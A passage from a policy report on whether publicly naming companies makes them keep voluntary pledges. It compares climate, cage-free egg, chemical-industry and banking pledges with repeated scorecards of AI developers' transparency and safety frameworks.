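The Compact has no comparable deadline or automatic penalty for bad conduct. Anyone may report a member for "systematic or egregious" abuse. The Compact then asks the company to comment and offers to help it improve. If the company refuses to discuss the matter for two months, the Compact can label it non-communicating. As a last resort, it may expel a company that has admitted serious abuse or been found guilty by a court or similar body. It also reserves the right to remove any company that damages the Compact's reputation. It asks everyone involved to make no public statements until the matter is resolved, which discourages public naming over the most serious allegations.

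A case from Paraguay shows how little this can achieve. The government had fined Yaguarete Porá, a Brazilian cattle company, over illegal forest clearing on the Ayoreo people's ancestral land. In 2010 the Ayoreo asked the Compact to expel the company. The Compact replied that it had "neither the resources nor the mandate" to investigate members, according to TriplePundit's *UN Global Compact Expels Thousands of Companies*. When the Compact announced its 3,123 expulsions two years later, Yaguarete Porá was still an active member, probably because its reports were up to date.

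In a 2006 statement carried by CSRwire, the Compact acknowledged that a company that doesn't report may still be following the principles. A small company with decent working conditions can therefore end up on the public list of expelled members because it has nobody to write the report, while a company that the government has fined can stay off the list by filing its reports.

Rasche proposes asking companies for a report before they join, describing what they already do and what they plan to change. Under a similar rule, the Seoul commitments would have been open only to companies that had already published a safety framework. Fewer companies would have signed in May 2024, but none of them would have lacked a framework the following February. Somebody would still have had to check whether companies followed their frameworks. Berliner and Prakash note that such checks are expensive and may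 deter companies from joining, as club theory also predicts.

The Compact cannot show whether naming holdouts works, because it has never named them. Its 2012 statement complained that most of the world's businesses had made no commitment and were "acting as a drag on sustainability efforts", but it named only the members it had expelled. A company that joins and then misses its reports is publicly labelled and later listed permanently among the expelled, while a company that never joins appears on neither list. A business that doubts it can keep up with the reporting is therefore safest staying out. The Compact could hardly list every business in the world that has not joined, but the leading AI developers missing from a safety pledge are few enough to list.

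## Public pledges with deadlines on climate, animal welfare and chemical safety

Members of the Global Compact promise to report every year, but not to achieve anything specific by a set date. Many companies have made more specific promises, such as cutting emissions by 2020 or buying no eggs from caged hens by 2025. Once the date has passed, anyone can compare the promise with the result. Programmes for chemical companies and banks had no comparable deadline, but they show what can happen when nobody checks the members and when opponents attack companies for joining.

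### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020 and reported them to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data through questionnaires. Each target ran for more than three years and covered most of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

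| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on the target before giving a result | 320 | 30.7% |

Counting only the companies that reported a result gives a success rate of 88%. Finnair is an example of how a target can disappear. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline announced in 2017 that it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% by 2020. Its financial statements for 2020 didn't mention this target, but the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

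Some of the 320 companies had replaced their target with a more ambitious one, so not all of them were hiding a failure. For the companies in this group that had promised to cut total emissions, Jiang and colleagues calculated from the companies' own data that 63% would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320, about 28% of the whole sample missed their targets, over three times the share that reported missing them.

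Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of only three of the 88 reported failures to meet targets, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. The twelve companies that issued press releases about their results had all met their targets, and all received coverage. Journalists seem to have relied largely on what companies told them.

Missing a target had no detectable effect on a company's share price, its environmental ratings, the tone of its press coverage or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders, though with only 88 failures, the researchers could have overlooked a small penalty. Companies' environmental ratings and press coverage had improved when they first announced the targets, and the researchers found no sign that companies lost these gains when they failed.

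FedEx and Kraft Heinz may be exceptions. News headlines reported that they had missed their targets, and over the next two weeks or so their shares did worse than expected, by 4.2% and 5.8%. Both also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. However, shares often move that much over twelve trading days for unrelated reasons, so the poor performance could easily be chance. The two companies attracted this attention partly because they were honest about missing their targets, which gives other companies a reason to keep quiet.

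Companies whose emissions received more press coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. This fits the idea that scrutiny helps, although companies in the news differ from others in many ways. In countries with carbon pricing or compulsory environmental disclosure, however, companies met fewer targets, because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropping a target may be less damaging than missing it for a company that would face more criticism for a miss.

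Most companies met their targets even though few people were watching. They had chosen the targets themselves, so many may have promised cuts that they expected to make anyway.

### Net-zero commitments marked as removed

A public register makes it harder to drop a promise unnoticed. The Science Based Targets initiative, whose register featured in the experiment on stock indices, gives companies 24 months to submit a target after they commit to setting one. In March 2024 it marked the net-zero commitments of 239 companies as "commitment removed" because they had failed to get a plan approved in time (Trellis, *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline*, 2024). The label doesn't show whether the companies were cutting emissions.

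Microsoft responded within days in *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment* (2024), saying that its goals had not changed and that it still had a shorter-term target approved by the initiative.

The label doesn't seem to have brought many companies back. Trellis' follow-up, *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi*, found that only 17 of the 239 had since gained approval for a net-zero target. Some turned to other standards. Reccessary's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice* reports that another initiative approved the French retailer Carrefour's targets, although Carrefour's net-zero commitment leaves out supply-chain emissions and might not have passed SBTi's review. Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart were waiting to see how SBTi would revise its rules.

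Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether even those 17 acted because of the label. The label may also have been too final, because a company whose commitment is gone can treat the matter as closed. Marking companies as late instead would have left them with a promise to keep. The initiative kept growing, from 164 companies with targets in late 2018 to more than 6,600 by November 2024 (The Invading Sea, 2024).

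### Eggs from hens outside cages

Animal welfare groups have put much more effort into following up with individual companies. They ask a supermarket, hotel chain or food manufacturer to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year. If private meetings fail, they may organise protests, contact the press or approach the company's business partners.

This pressure probably does persuade companies to sign. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review by a research group that serves animal advocates, describes a 2018 investigation by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge. Many large companies announced pledges soon after campaigners targeted them, sometimes in joint press releases, and new pledges paused when campaigns did. However, campaigners may have picked companies that were close to agreeing anyway, and Faunalytics notes that nobody has a full database of which companies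 the groups approached and when.

The groups then track whether companies keep their pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection organisations, publishes a yearly report that sorts companies into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs". According to The Humane League's *Fair and Fowl 2025* (2025), companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* gives the previous year's figure as 89%.

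The largest group of pledges, more than 1,000 or about 40% of the total, was due in 2025. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64% of all pledges due by 2025, compared with 93% of those due by 2024. The 64% includes the older pledges, so the rate for pledges due in 2025 must be lower. It would be about 35% if as many pledges were due in 2025 as in all earlier years combined. The final figure could be higher, because some companies may have met the deadline but not yet reported it by February.

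Companies that fall behind often blame high prices or a shortage of cage-free eggs. They are partly right, since one researcher estimated that 75% of American hens would need to be cage-free for companies to keep all their pledges, and only 46% were, up from 6% in 2015. But egg producers had little reason to build barns when companies might not buy the eggs. In a survey of 37 American producers, none expected a lasting shortage in 2025 or 2026. The original deadlines may also have been unrealistic. Faunalytics says companies often chose a date because campaigners pressed for it or other companies had used it.

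It is fairly easy to check whether a company has kept this promise. A hen is either in a cage or not, and a company can calculate what share of its eggs come from cage-free farms. Campaigners read the company's reports, ask its suppliers, or rely on outside audits, but they often have to trust what the company says. Percentages can also mislead. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels were "aligned" with its commitment in 2025, but that includes hotels that serve no eggs, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners.

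The overall rates also count pledges rather than hens, so a small restaurant chain affects them as much as a giant supermarket does. The groups that publish the rates are judging their own campaigns. They have an interest in showing donors that the campaigns work, though they also gain from identifying laggards to target next.

Laws explain some of the progress. The European Union banned the barest cages in 2012, and eleven American states have restricted cages. Faunalytics cites a study of 44 countries over 13 years that tried to account for such laws. Each additional corporate pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living outside cages, or 3.5 points for every hundred pledges. Companies may be more willing to pledge where farms are already changing, so the pledges may not have caused all of this increase.

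### What campaigners did after the deadline

Campaigners have renewed pressure on companies that missed the 2025 deadline. The Humane League's *These Household Brands Broke Their Word* (2026) names four American food companies, including Land O'Lakes, and lets supporters message their executives. In *Kroger sells eggs from extreme confinement*, Cervini (2026) asks the public to pressure the supermarket chain Kroger, which also missed its deadline.

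Campaigning against a company that delays its pledge can produce a new promise. Ahold Delhaize, which owns several American supermarket chains, had delayed its 2025 cage-free target. Faunalytics reports that after a campaign against it, the company committed to going cage-free by 2032. Campaigners count this as a success, but it gives the company seven more years, and nobody will know until then whether it kept its promise.

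Other companies have narrowed their promises. The ten companies in *Asia Left Behind* had all promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025, and none had confirmed doing so in Asia by November 2026. Unilever reports that all its eggs in Europe and North America are cage-free, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%. It plans to end its global commitment. Kraft Heinz's new policy covers only North America and Europe. The catering company Sodexo has set deadlines as late as 2035 in some countries.

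These companies have kept their pledges mostly where campaigners are strongest and cage-free eggs are easiest to buy, so it's hard to tell which of the two explains the pattern. But Hilton reports that its managed hotels in the Philippines use only cage-free eggs, so at least some hotels in Asia can find enough of them.

### The same campaigners with a harder request

Many of the same groups also ask companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat. It requires more space, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due by 2025. About three-quarters of the companies with those deadlines had not published any progress.

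A German report, Lebensmittel Fortschritt's *Masthuhn-Report 2026* (2026), found a similar gap. Of 64 food companies, 45 had signed up to the equivalent European standard. Gschweng (2026) reports in *Masthühner* that only three had fully delivered and most had moved their deadline to 2030.

Production costs don't obviously account for the difference between eggs and chicken. Faunalytics puts the extra cost at 8% to 19% or more for cage-free housing and 6% to 22% for chicken that meets the new standard. But the chicken campaign began later, and a company has to make several changes to fulfil its pledge. In Britain, many companies have given their chickens more space while resisting the switch to slower-growing breeds, which is the expensive part. This progress wouldn't appear in a tracker that records only full compliance, but giving equal credit for each requirement would exaggerate it.

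Dutch companies have done much better. The entire Dutch chicken industry now meets a standard stricter than the Better Chicken Commitment, which Faunalytics attributes to cooperation throughout the supply chain. Companies may therefore need help coordinating a costly change, as well as pressure to make it.

### Chemical companies that checked themselves

Responsible Care, the programme the American chemical industry created after the Bhopal disaster, asked companies to improve without saying by how much or by when. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes more than 100 management practices that members agreed to adopt. A company could satisfy the requirement for ongoing waste reduction, for example, by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the trade association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

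The association used a private form of naming, in which executives discussed one another's performance at closed meetings. It believed that embarrassment was its most effective means of pressure. King and Lenox's study is therefore a useful test of whether shame among peers can work without publicity.

They compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using government records on 3,606 chemical facilities. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size that made similar products.

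Companies that polluted heavily for their industry were more likely to be members, and King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster. In one analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, they found no clear effect either way. That analysis depended on the few facilities whose membership changed, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

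Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this problem with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, Dow Chemical might join because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, which would also make its plant in Louisiana a member. If membership works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme.

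On average, joining the programme did not reduce pollution from members' plants. In some versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, was 7% to 9% higher than it would have been outside the programme, enough to cancel out about a year of normal progress. The method relies on the debatable assumption that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much easier to clean up the company's others. But if lessons did spread between plants, members' results should have looked better.

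The industry responded to such criticism by tightening the programme. It told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old practices with a modern management system (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members also had to get certification from an outside auditor.

Even third-party certification had no detectable benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no clear effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results are evidence against the theory that outside audits make members keep their pledges. One likely explanation is that auditors checked whether companies had the right management systems, which a company can have without reducing its pollution.

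The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. But it gives no figures for non-members, who may have improved just as much.

### Banks attacked for belonging

Companies that make pledges usually worry about criticism for doing too little. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance also faced *counter-pressure*, meaning punishment for joining. The alliance began in 2021 with United Nations backing. Its members promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, and it had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

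Some American lawmakers alleged that membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance broke antitrust law, because competing banks were agreeing on a common policy. Banks began to leave after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. Goldman Sachs left in early December, and the other five of the six largest American banks had followed by early January 2025. Canada's largest banks also began leaving that January, and banks in other countries left later in the year, including HSBC in July and Barclays in August.

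The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it gave banks more flexibility in setting climate targets, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports. But this did little to help banks whose critics objected to membership itself. In late August the alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on replacing membership with voluntary guidance. Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

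A similar alliance of asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left. The alliance later dropped its requirement that members commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* found that five of the six large American banks that left the alliance had kept their own climate targets, while Wells Fargo had dropped its targets. A count of the alliance's members would not have shown this difference. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, considers the five banks' targets too weak.

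In the last row of the invented example from the theory section, the company complied because staying out cost 110 and real compliance cost only 100. If counter-pressure from opponents adds a cost of 30 for every signatory, real compliance costs 130 and the company is better off staying out.

It is hard to tell how much the attacks mattered, because the election also changed what banks could expect from government climate policy, and some may already have regretted their promises. But the order of departures suggests that each exit made the next one easier, since a bank that left in August 2025, after many others, was less likely to stand out than one that left in December 2024. Opponents could also use the public list of members, which was meant to give banks credit, to choose whom to attack.

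### Which features went with delivery

| Pledge | What companies had to do | Deadline | Who followed up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2024 | Stop buying eggs from caged hens | Yes | Campaigners, company by company | 93% fulfilled |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2025 (includes the row above) | Same | Yes | Same | 64% fulfilled |
| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | Meet five requirements | Yes | Many of the same campaigners | 6% fulfilled |
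| Emissions targets for 2020 | Make a cut the company chose | Yes | Almost nobody | 61% met, 31% dropped |
| Net-zero commitments removed in 2024 | Get a target approved | Yes | A public register | 17 of 239 later approved |
| Responsible Care | Adopt management practices | No | The trade association, in private | No detectable benefit |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Set targets and move towards net zero | 2050 | The alliance, while opponents attacked members | Closed in 2025 |

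The promises varied in difficulty, so the percentages don't measure how well naming worked. Companies that set their own emissions targets could choose easy ones. The 239 companies in the net-zero row had already missed a deadline, so their low success rate can't be compared with the rates for all egg or chicken pledges.

Comparing the egg and chicken pledges is more informative, since many of the same campaigners asked for both. The comparison suggests that companies keep their pledges more often when the task is single and clear and outsiders can tell whether it has been done. For AI companies, publishing a safety framework is more like the egg pledge, while following it under commercial pressure is more like the chicken pledge.

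A deadline alone seems to achieve little. Every pledge in the first five rows had one, and the results ranged from 93% to 6%. But without a deadline, a company can always say it is still making progress, as members of Responsible Care could. Giving every company the same deadline also has a drawback, because when hundreds miss it, campaigners can't run a serious campaign against each one, and a late company can point to the others.

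Naming a particular company is probably most useful for getting it to sign. The timing of the egg pledges is decent evidence for this, while the register's list of 239 companies produced few returns. A supermarket with protesters outside is under more immediate pressure than a company listed among hundreds on a website.

Follow-up matters because companies can still meet their pledges after the deadline. Among egg pledges due by 2023, the share fulfilled rose from 89% to 93% after the campaigners' first count. Some of those late companies would have finished without follow-up, but a tracker that stopped at the deadline would have missed them. Companies that dropped their 2020 emissions targets, by contrast, usually faced no follow-up.

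## AI company scorecards repeated over several years

If naming works, AI companies scored year after year should improve. Two scorecards have run long enough to check this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has had three editions since 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has had four since late 2024. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments and SaferAI's study of safety frameworks mostly describe companies at one point in time, but they help explain why some score higher than others.

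### Three rounds of the transparency index

The transparency index covers 100 items of information about a company's foundation model, the large general-purpose model behind products such as chatbots. The company gets a point for each item it discloses adequately. Points are given for openness rather than safety, so a company could earn one by clearly describing a weak safeguard.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the method has changed:

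| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The researchers kept the same 100 items in 2024 but asked companies to file reports, which could include information they had never published. On average, companies disclosed something new on 16.6 items. If each of those items earned a point, they would account for most of the 21-point rise. Some of these points were easy to earn. Several companies clarified, for example, that they had not used human workers to create training data. Others revealed how much computing power they had used.

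This is fairly good evidence that scoring AI companies can change what they disclose. The new information appeared in the reports the researchers had requested, so a new law or a competitor's behaviour is unlikely to explain it. But it shows the combined effect of a direct request and the prospect of a public score, and companies that didn't want to answer could decline to take part.

Something similar happened within the 2025 edition when the researchers sent each company its draft scores. On average, companies then clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 items. Final scores were almost ten points higher than the drafts. Part of that increase probably came from companies pointing out information the researchers had missed.

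### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) therefore says that transparency declined after improving the year before. The averages exaggerate the decline because the set of companies and the questions had both changed.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index and averaged about 22 points, while the nine returning companies averaged 49. The table below tracks those nine. Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores each for Anthropic and Meta, and the table uses the ones that match the overall average.

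| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not included | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not included | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | Above 66 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not included | 55 | 18 |

The companies scored in both years averaged 53 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, excluding AI21 Labs, whose exact 2024 score is missing. Companies joining and leaving the index therefore explain roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the overall average.

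Harder questions may explain some of the remaining six points. In 2025, the researchers kept nine of the 100 items unchanged, adapted 36 from older ones and added 55 new ones. Previously, a company could earn a point for describing a language model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore lose points. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the new criteria when it announced the lower average, but the two averages alone don't show the change.

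Anthropic and Mistral also stopped filing their own reports, so the researchers compiled reports on both companies from public sources. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those that companies prepared, partly because less open companies are less likely to file. On six items that anyone can check, such as whether a company has released its model's weights, companies that filed reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the overall gap, which suggests that filing a report raises a company's score considerably.

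Some companies became more secretive despite two earlier rounds of public scores. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral lost points partly because its flagship model was no longer available for anyone to download, which was a change in business strategy as much as in openness.

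The six companies that appeared in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025, even though the questions became harder. Amazon and AI21 Labs, which started lowest, gained the most, while Meta and OpenAI, which started highest, lost the most. The low scores may have spurred Amazon and AI21 Labs to disclose more, as poorly rated polluters also improved more than others. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

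No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The next one will be harder to interpret, because the researchers matched some of their questions about training data to a summary that EU law requires developers to publish. They expect the law to raise scores, which would be real progress in transparency but not a result of the index.

### Avoiding the bottom without aiming for the top

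The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that major developers want to avoid particularly low rankings but have little reason to be highly transparent. If so, naming might set a minimum standard among prominent companies without encouraging them to go much beyond it.

The clustering is weak evidence for this, because these companies have other things in common. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, and they may regard their computing resources as a commercial secret. They also have enough staff to write usage policies, which earn points elsewhere in the index. Those facts alone could put them in the middle, even if their executives were unaware of the index. Meta also fits the theory poorly, since it fell from first to last among the six long-standing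 companies.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the prediction that companies respond more when their audience cares about what a rating measures. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. But Amazon is in the same group and scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee a high score.

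Participation fell between 2024, when 14 of the 19 developers the researchers contacted filed reports, and 2025, when only seven of 23 did. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company that declined did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Of the 16 companies that did not file in 2025, the researchers compiled reports for six they considered especially important and gave the other ten no score.

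This gives companies a reason to refuse if they expect a poor result. Researchers could remove that incentive by scoring every company they contact from public documents and clearly marking which companies supplied their own information. That would take more work, although AI tools can help. In 2025 the researchers tested an AI agent that found an average of 13 relevant items per company that the human team had overlooked. It also retrieved irrelevant material, so experts still had to check its findings.

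### Grades that move by small amounts

The Future of Life Institute has kept its indicators more stable. Its July 2026 edition has 37, of which 35 were carried over from the previous edition. The two new ones cover major safety incidents and military use of AI. Earlier editions came out in late 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. The table compares the December 2025 and July 2026 editions.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
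|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Only Meta's grade rose, while four companies' grades fell. This doesn't look like steady improvement under public scrutiny, but some of the changes are too small to mean much. For example, OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, and Meta earned its D+ by the same margin.

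Differences between reviewers could easily produce changes of that size. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, and each domain score is the average of several reviewers' grades. If one of five reviewers lowers a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, the company's overall score falls by about 0.03. The panel also gained a new member in 2026. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagree. On the transparency index, by contrast, pairs of researchers initially agreed on 89% of their decisions in 2025.

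The declines at xAI and DeepSeek are larger. If the grade boundaries were the same in December, xAI's score fell by at least 0.35 and DeepSeek's by at least 0.53.

In 2026 xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. Whether a company answered is one of the indicators. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, promoted by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Critics can reasonably object that the institute is rewarding companies for cooperating with it and sharing its politics, since a developer could test its models carefully and still oppose a ban.

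The institute has a better case for the survey than for the statement. Public documents often leave out details of whistleblowing policies and outside testing, and the institute publishes companies' answers in full, so recording which companies answered is useful to readers. Giving companies credit for answering is harder to justify, because good answers can already earn them better grades on the subjects covered.

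The two indicators probably have a modest effect, because they are among ten in one of the six domains. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, each could change a company's overall score by up to about 0.07. That would have been enough to lift xAI from an F to a D−, but it explains only a small part of the company's decline. Reviewers can choose their own weights, however, so the true effect could be larger or zero.

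Companies did better on sharing information than on preparing for the most extreme risks. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for preparedness, and six of the nine companies failed on preparedness. The gap may arise because companies respond to scrutiny mainly by publishing things. It could also mean that publishing is much easier than working out how to control AI systems more capable than people.

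eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the grades as certifications of how safely individual models perform.

### Why early signers scored higher

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories of the White House commitments only once, using evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of the 30 yes-or-no questions, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the answers. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

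The average is somewhat inflated. Half of the companies received all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images, although they made no models that produced either. This raised each of their scores by 13 percentage points.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, whether the average is 17%, as in the study's summary, or 23%, as in its results section. The figures differ because Palantir receives full marks in the detailed table but is listed in the text among the companies with zero.

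A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described their measures against theft of model weights. They credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different companies and questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Companies may also have described protections they already had.

The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were a better match for the commitments, which would make the gap a selection effect rather than a sign of early signers' enthusiasm. The first group's two extra months probably don't explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers scored them.

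Inflection's score supports this explanation. It was the only company in the first group outside the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored 37%, below the second group's average. The other six early signers averaged 74%. The higher scores therefore seem to be specific to the forum's large developers rather than shared by early signers in general, although one company is weak evidence. Some commitments also made little sense for certain signatories, since a company that rarely develops its own models has few weights to protect.

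Similarly, companies that had signed at least part of the EU code scored 11 points higher on the 2025 transparency index than those that had not, though the gap shrinks to four points without IBM. Wan and colleagues believe that the code, which came out halfway through their work, had not yet affected how much companies disclosed.

### What companies could copy from one another

In a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues compared the promises in twelve safety frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational, so a score of 34% is not like a failing exam grade.

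They also combined the best score any company had achieved on each of their 65 criteria. A company that matched all of these scores would get 54%, three times the median. This makes it harder for a company to claim that stronger promises are unrealistic, because at least one peer has already made each of them.

The size of the gap depends on the subject:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
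|---|---|---|
| Governing risk, including who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Other industries have long had senior risk officers, internal auditors and board committees that oversee risk. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audits. AI companies could copy these arrangements from each other or from banks, so public naming may have the best chance of producing quick changes here. Setting measurable limits on the risks from AI is harder, and even the best frameworks do it poorly.

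The 54% figure is probably a little too high. It uses the highest of twelve judgements on every criterion, so it will include some that were too generous. Companies outside the five leading developers also had the best score on 16 criteria. A company with less powerful models can promise strict safeguards more easily, because it may never have to use them.

G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They also publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was too lenient, but a company that works with a rater has a good idea of what the rater looks for.

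The scores cover what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do. For example, Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, even though its framework promised to share such results. A company might also have stronger safeguards than its framework describes.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. In August 2025 xAI replaced several uses of "would" in its February version with "may", and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed a numerical benchmark for how much a model might speed up AI research, and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Both companies lost points on the affected criteria. Neither gave a clear public explanation for its revisions,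 whereas Anthropic published a long one when it decided in 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally.

These comparisons are more reliable than most changes in average scores because the researchers applied the same criteria to two versions of the same document. SaferAI's original 2024 ratings are less useful for measuring change. They were also based on research papers and model cards, so a company's score could fall simply because SaferAI stopped counting those sources.

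### Finding something to compare

Repeated scoring can reveal that a company has stopped disclosing something or weakened a promise. It can't show what the company would have done if nobody had been scoring it, because nearly every major AI developer appears on at least one scorecard.

Researchers could test whether the transparency index makes companies more open by comparing items on the index instead of comparing companies. The index introduced 55 new items in 2025, and researchers could use archived documents to work out how companies would have scored on them in 2023 and 2024. If the index makes companies more open, they should have improved faster on the items it was already scoring. If they improved equally on both sets, something else was probably responsible.

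This test has a weakness, because the researchers added items on subjects that had become more important, and companies may have had other reasons to disclose more or less about them. Choosing at random which new items to announce first would solve the problem.

The Future of Life Institute could run a similar experiment with the recommendations it publishes for each company. It could write twice as many as it needs, publish a random half, and check at the next edition whether companies had acted on more of the published ones than the unpublished ones. It would have to withhold some safety advice for about six months, but it could limit the experiment to minor recommendations so that nothing urgent is held back.

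### Where the scorecards disagree

Companies' positions depend heavily on which scorecard one reads:

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | White House commitments, 2024 evidence | Safety framework, SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | 83% | 33% |
| Google | 41 | C | 77% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 39 | Not graded | 67% | 18% |
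| IBM | 95 | Not graded | 53% | Not rated |
| xAI | 14 | F | Not a signatory | 16% |
| Mistral | 18 | F | Not a signatory | No framework |

IBM has the highest score ever on the transparency index but the lowest on the White House commitments among the six signatories in this table. OpenAI leads on those commitments but scores below IBM, Anthropic, Google and Amazon on transparency. Anthropic does well almost everywhere, while xAI and Mistral do badly on both indexes that include them.

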